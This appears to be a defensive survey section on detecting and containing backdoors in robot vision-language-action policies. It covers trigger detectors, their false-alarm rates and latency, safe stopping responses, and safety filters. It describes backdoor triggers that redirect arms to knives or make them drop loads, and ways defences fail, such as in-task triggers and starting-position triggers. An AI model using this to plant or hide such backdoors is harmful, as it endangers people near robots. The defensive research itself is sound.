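A developer who can't rule out a backdoor before release has to rely on defences that run while the robot works. Researchers have tested most of these defences only in simulation, which can be paused until a slow detector finishes, and where a false alarm wastes only computing time. On a physical robot, the detector may have only milliseconds to finish, and the robot must respond to every alarm, even if only by stopping.

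### Defences tested on real arms

TrustVLA finds a visual trigger and paints it out. Fu and colleagues tested it on a six-jointed arm running π0.5 with a BadVLA backdoor. The trigger was a purple wooden block. One task was to put imitation strawberries in a bowl, and the other was to put an orange block on a plate and stack a red block on top. The table shows how many of 30 runs succeeded.

| Condition | Strawberries | Blocks |
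|---|---|---|
| Policy without a backdoor | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored policy, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger present | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger present, TrustVLA running | 15 | 24 |

TrustVLA restored most of the success that the trigger had removed. It could not restore the nine strawberry runs that the backdoored policy lost even without the trigger, a drop large enough that a careful buyer might have noticed it. The results are also imprecise, because 24 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true success rate from 63% to 90%. All the runs started from fixed set-ups, and the published results include no false alarm rate for the physical arm.

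The hardware test of *TMT*, the detector that monitors changes between a model's layers, used a WidowX arm running π0.5 with Zhou and colleagues' redirection backdoor. In one example, the arm was told to put a carrot in a pot, but an eggplant triggered the backdoor and the arm picked up a knife instead. The researchers trained the detector on clean runs of two tasks and tested it on two others. It caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

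On the real arm, RND, a simple novelty detector, matched TMT's perfect score using only readings of the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. In simulation, with the same policy model and type of attack, RND had caught no triggered runs on unfamiliar tasks and had flagged a quarter of the clean ones. The triggered movements on the real arm were therefore probably much easier to tell from normal ones, so TMT's score is weak evidence that a robot needs a detector this complex.

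Three other detectors in the test caught every triggered run but also flagged 17–67% of the clean ones. TrustVLA caught no triggered runs and flagged 8.3% of the clean ones, which matches its poor results against the same type of backdoor in simulation.

Li and colleagues ran 30 trials of Bera, which rebuilds suspicious parts of the image, for each combination of model and task, with random repositioning between trials. The unsafe motions in these trials included hitting a teddy bear and colliding with the table. A defence that blurs and regenerates the entire image made the robot worse at pulling out a tissue when no trigger was present. Its successes fell from 23 in 30 to 11, whereas with Bera they stayed at 23.

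### A test on industrial arms

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack and a defence on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. The policy learned from demonstrations but took no written instructions, so it was not a VLA. In one task the arm sorted grey and black screws into two containers, and in the other it placed workshop items on a tray by colour. The backdoor made the arm drop a black screw or a roll of blue solder wire while lifting it.

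Across the two arms and two tasks, the backdoored policies completed the task in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs without the trigger and carried out the attack in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs with it. The triggers were common workshop objects near the edge of the overhead camera's view.

The defence uses clean recordings to identify which parts of the image belong to the task. It looks outside those parts for regions that attract unusual attention from the policy and removes them before the policy receives the image. The researchers compared it with fine-tuning on three amounts of clean data, using five triggered runs of the screw task for each method.

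| Defence | Runs with the attack | Runs with the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, two smaller amounts | 4 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each |
| Fine-tuning, largest amount | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Filtering outside the task area | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The last row is puzzling because the attack and success counts add up to six. The arm may have dropped a screw and picked it up again, or the two counts may come from separate runs. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. The study, described in the paper as preliminary, gives good reason to test this defence further, but five runs are too few to show that a factory could depend on it.

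### Triggers that belong in the room

The filter on the industrial arms works only if the trigger is outside the task area. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put the trigger on one of the task objects or on the arm itself. The arm would sometimes hide such a trigger as it moved, which might make the backdoor less reliable. If the filter erased the screw along with a mark on it, the robot could not do its job.

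Ordinary objects are harder to recognise as triggers, and they can also cause false alarms. If the clean recordings contain no mugs, a detector may raise an alarm at every mug, whether or not the policy has a backdoor.

If the trigger is the arm's starting position, erasing parts of the image won't remove it. *State Backdoor* reports that image compression and fine-pruning failed to stop its attack. Returning the robot to a fixed home position before each task might avoid the trigger, but not if the attacker chose that position or someone altered the calibration that defines it.

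Lighting and viewpoint affect both the backdoor and the detector. Shade can make a coloured trigger harder for the policy to recognise, while evening light or a knocked camera can make a clean scene look unfamiliar to the detector. Clean recordings from one afternoon are a poor baseline for a robot that works all year. A developer needs recordings from different times of day, and probably new ones whenever someone moves the camera.

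### How much time a defence has

*TMT* left two older detectors, STRIP and TeCo, out of its hardware test because they run the policy several times for each image, which was too slow for the robot. In TrustVLA's simulated tests, one run of the policy took about 107 milliseconds on a data-centre computer, so running it on 20 altered copies of an image, one after another, would take more than two seconds.

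Detectors that reuse the policy's internal numbers are much faster. TMT's token score takes about 3 milliseconds. In one set of TrustVLA tests, routine monitoring took an average of 18 milliseconds per query. With the trigger present, the average rose to 49 milliseconds, although TrustVLA searched for the trigger in only 7.5% of queries. If monitoring itself took equally long in both cases, each search must have taken about

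(49.2 − 17.6) / 0.075 ≈ 420 milliseconds

An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel more than 8 centimetres in that time, so it would have to pause during the search.

Robots often have slower onboard computers. In the industrial study, the filter made no practical difference on a powerful desktop graphics card. On a small Nvidia Jetson computer, it added about two seconds to each task cycle, reducing the cycles completed in ten minutes from 32 to 29. This 9% loss of output is not trivial, though a factory might accept it.

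#### From trigger to harm

The most important delay is between the trigger's appearance and the first harmful motion. A cup dropped from 20 centimetres hits the table after 0.2 seconds. If the robot queries its policy every half second, an alarm at the next query comes too late. To prevent the drop, the detector has to finish checking each image before the robot acts on it.

At the same pace, TMT's average delays in simulation would be almost three seconds for the gripper-opening attack and about 0.15 seconds for the redirection attack.

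### What zero false alarms means

*TMT* reports 30 rollouts for each of its two test tasks but does not specify how many were clean. Two other detectors had false alarm rates of 8.33% and 10%, which correspond to 5 and 6 alarms in 60 runs. With only 30 clean runs, 8.33% would mean 2.5 alarms, so the zero false alarms came from 60 clean runs.

Suppose the true false alarm rate is p. The chance of getting no alarms in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

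(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 60 runs, p is about 5%, so a robot that does 500 runs a day could stop needlessly up to 25 times a day. If a worker needed five minutes to check and restart it each time, that would take up to about two hours a day.

At 500 runs a day, the 0.15% limit given earlier for TrustVLA in simulation allows an average of 0.75 false stops a day, or about five a week. That limit applies only to the simulator. When *TMT* tested TrustVLA on the WidowX arm with a different type of backdoor, TrustVLA raised false alarms in 5 of the 60 clean runs. That rate would produce about 42 false stops a day.

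To show that a detector stops the robot less than once a day on average, a developer would need about 1,500 clean runs on the real robot without a single alarm. At one minute each, these would take 25 hours, which is feasible for a factory. The formula also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the robot's future work. Low sun through a window, for example, might set off the detector in every run that afternoon, and 1,500 runs under steady laboratory lights would not reveal this.

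### What the robot should do after an alarm

Stopping a robot when a monitor flags a problem can itself be dangerous. Ma and colleagues point out that the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. A robot holding a pan of hot oil can safely stop above the stove, but not above someone's arm. If it cuts all power, brakes may hold the robot's arm in place while the gripper lets go of the pan.

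IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting power immediately, braking under power and then cutting it, and stopping while keeping the power on. For a robot holding a load, the third is often the safest, provided the backdoored policy can no longer send commands.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared possible responses in simulation. An OpenVLA policy carried an object that could short-circuit a battery if it came close to both terminals. A filter predicted the object's path and rejected any motion that would bring it too close. The table shows the results for one version of the filter, with 192 runs for each response.

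| Response to a rejected motion | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| Move away from the terminals | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Make a small correction to the motion | 45.3% | 15.6% |
| Take the first acceptable motion from a list | 51.6% | 35.9% |

Task success was about 30 percentage points lower when the robot held still than when it moved away, and holding still was no safer. The filter intervened at 21% of steps when the robot held still and at less than 2% when it moved away. A robot that holds still stays next to the hazard, and its policy probably keeps outputting the same motion. Small corrections also left the object near the terminals.

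Cao and colleagues also found that a monitor reacting only to contact did not reduce the hazard, because two-thirds of the hazardous events in one set of tests involved no contact.

Their filter had the terminals' locations, so it could calculate which way to retreat. A backdoor alarm usually doesn't indicate which way to move. The robot might retrace its last few motions, because that space was free a moment ago, or lower its load onto a clear surface. Ordinary control software should carry out this manoeuvre, because using the policy to choose a safe action would give control back to the backdoor. The software would still have to check whether someone had stepped into the robot's path.

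Stopping safely is harder for vehicles. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres every second, and braking to a halt in a busy lane could cause a collision. To pull over safely, the car would need a second controller that can steer, brake and detect traffic without relying on the suspect policy.

### Limits that do not depend on the policy

A developer can also limit what the robot can do, whatever the policy commands. These limits apply in every run, so they don't depend on an alarm and work even against triggers nobody knows about, though they don't detect backdoors.

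The simplest safeguards are fixed limits. *LabGuard* (2026), which describes safeguards for laboratory robots, keeps the robot's hand within a box-shaped region and each joint away from the ends of its range and below 80% of its maximum speed. Limiting speed reduces harm more than proportionally because a moving arm's energy depends on the square of its speed. A moving part with an effective mass of 5 kilograms carries 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second.

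Safety limits on an industrial robot can block some of the harmful motions a backdoored policy commands. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, last revised in 2025, covers protective stops and robots that share space with people. Such a robot may slow down and stop as a person approaches, or limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. Zhang and colleagues note that industrial controllers may cut short or reject a motion that exceeds their limits. An attacker therefore has to design harmful motions that stay within those limits. For this protection to hold, the limits should be enforced by a separate controller that the policy's software can't change.

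#### How a safety filter works

Fixed limits can't keep a robot arm away from a moving hand, so engineers use safety filters, which correct each command just before the robot carries it out. Many rely on a control barrier function, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast to compute and minimally invasive.

The function h measures how far the robot is from danger. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows a motion only if

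rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Suppose h is the distance in centimetres between the gripper and the edge of a safety zone around someone's hand, and α is 2 per second. At 20 centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to 40 centimetres per second. At 5 centimetres, the limit is 10 centimetres per second, and at the boundary the gripper may not come any closer. If the policy commands something faster, the filter substitutes the permitted motion closest to the command. A robot that starts in the safe region and obeys this rule exactly never leaves it.

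*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and checks many points on the arm and the held object against it. In a version of LIBERO with added obstacles, π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of runs without the filter, 76.7% with a filter that ignored the held object, and 91.2% with the full filter. With the full filter, overall task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, but it fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in the suite that varies the target object.

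The team also demonstrated the filter on a Franka arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The policy produced new motions 10 times a second and the filter corrected them 150 times a second, so it could react while an action chunk was still running. However, the filter's guarantee doesn't cover objects that no camera or laser scanner has detected, and avoiding a fast-moving obstacle may require the arm to move faster than it can.

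Other filters predict the result of a motion before allowing it. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter with an exact simulator improved safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. As with SEAL, a real robot would have only an approximate model.

#### When the filter confuses the policy

A filter can push the robot into positions that its demonstrations never covered, where the policy may fail. To address this, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026, *Intervention-Robust VLA*) trained policies on demonstrations that completed the same task along different paths. On a real Franka arm with obstacles in the way, this raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 0% to as much as 90%.

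The same effect could cause false alarms in backdoor detectors. If a filter moves the arm around a person's hand, a detector trained on undisturbed runs may treat the unusual position as a sign of a trigger. A developer who uses both should record the detector's clean runs with the filter on, and include some in which the filter has to act.

### Harm inside the limits

A robot can cause serious harm without moving fast, pressing hard or hitting anything. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of an arm that inserts a battery backwards or puts an object in the wrong container. Every motion would pass a check on speed, force and workspace, and so might the motions of a robot that carries a knife to a child's chair.

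Some filters might catch part of this by accident. Wilkinson and colleagues built a filter that treats every object as an obstacle, except those the task description says the robot should handle. If a trigger made the arm reach for the cookies when the instruction named the soup, the filter should keep the arm from touching the cookies. In simulation, the filter blocked a policy that was trying to pick up an object it wasn't allowed to touch. None of the policies they tested had a backdoor, so the filter's effect on a triggered robot is unknown.

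The same filter would not stop a backdoor that opens the gripper, because it corrects only the motion of the arm's joints. A developer could add a separate rule that the gripper may open only when the held object is just above a surface in the approved area. This should prevent the attack on the industrial arms, where the robot let go while lifting. The rule would sometimes block a legitimate release, for example when the robot hands a tool to a person. It also would not prevent the reversed battery, because the robot releases the battery in the right place.
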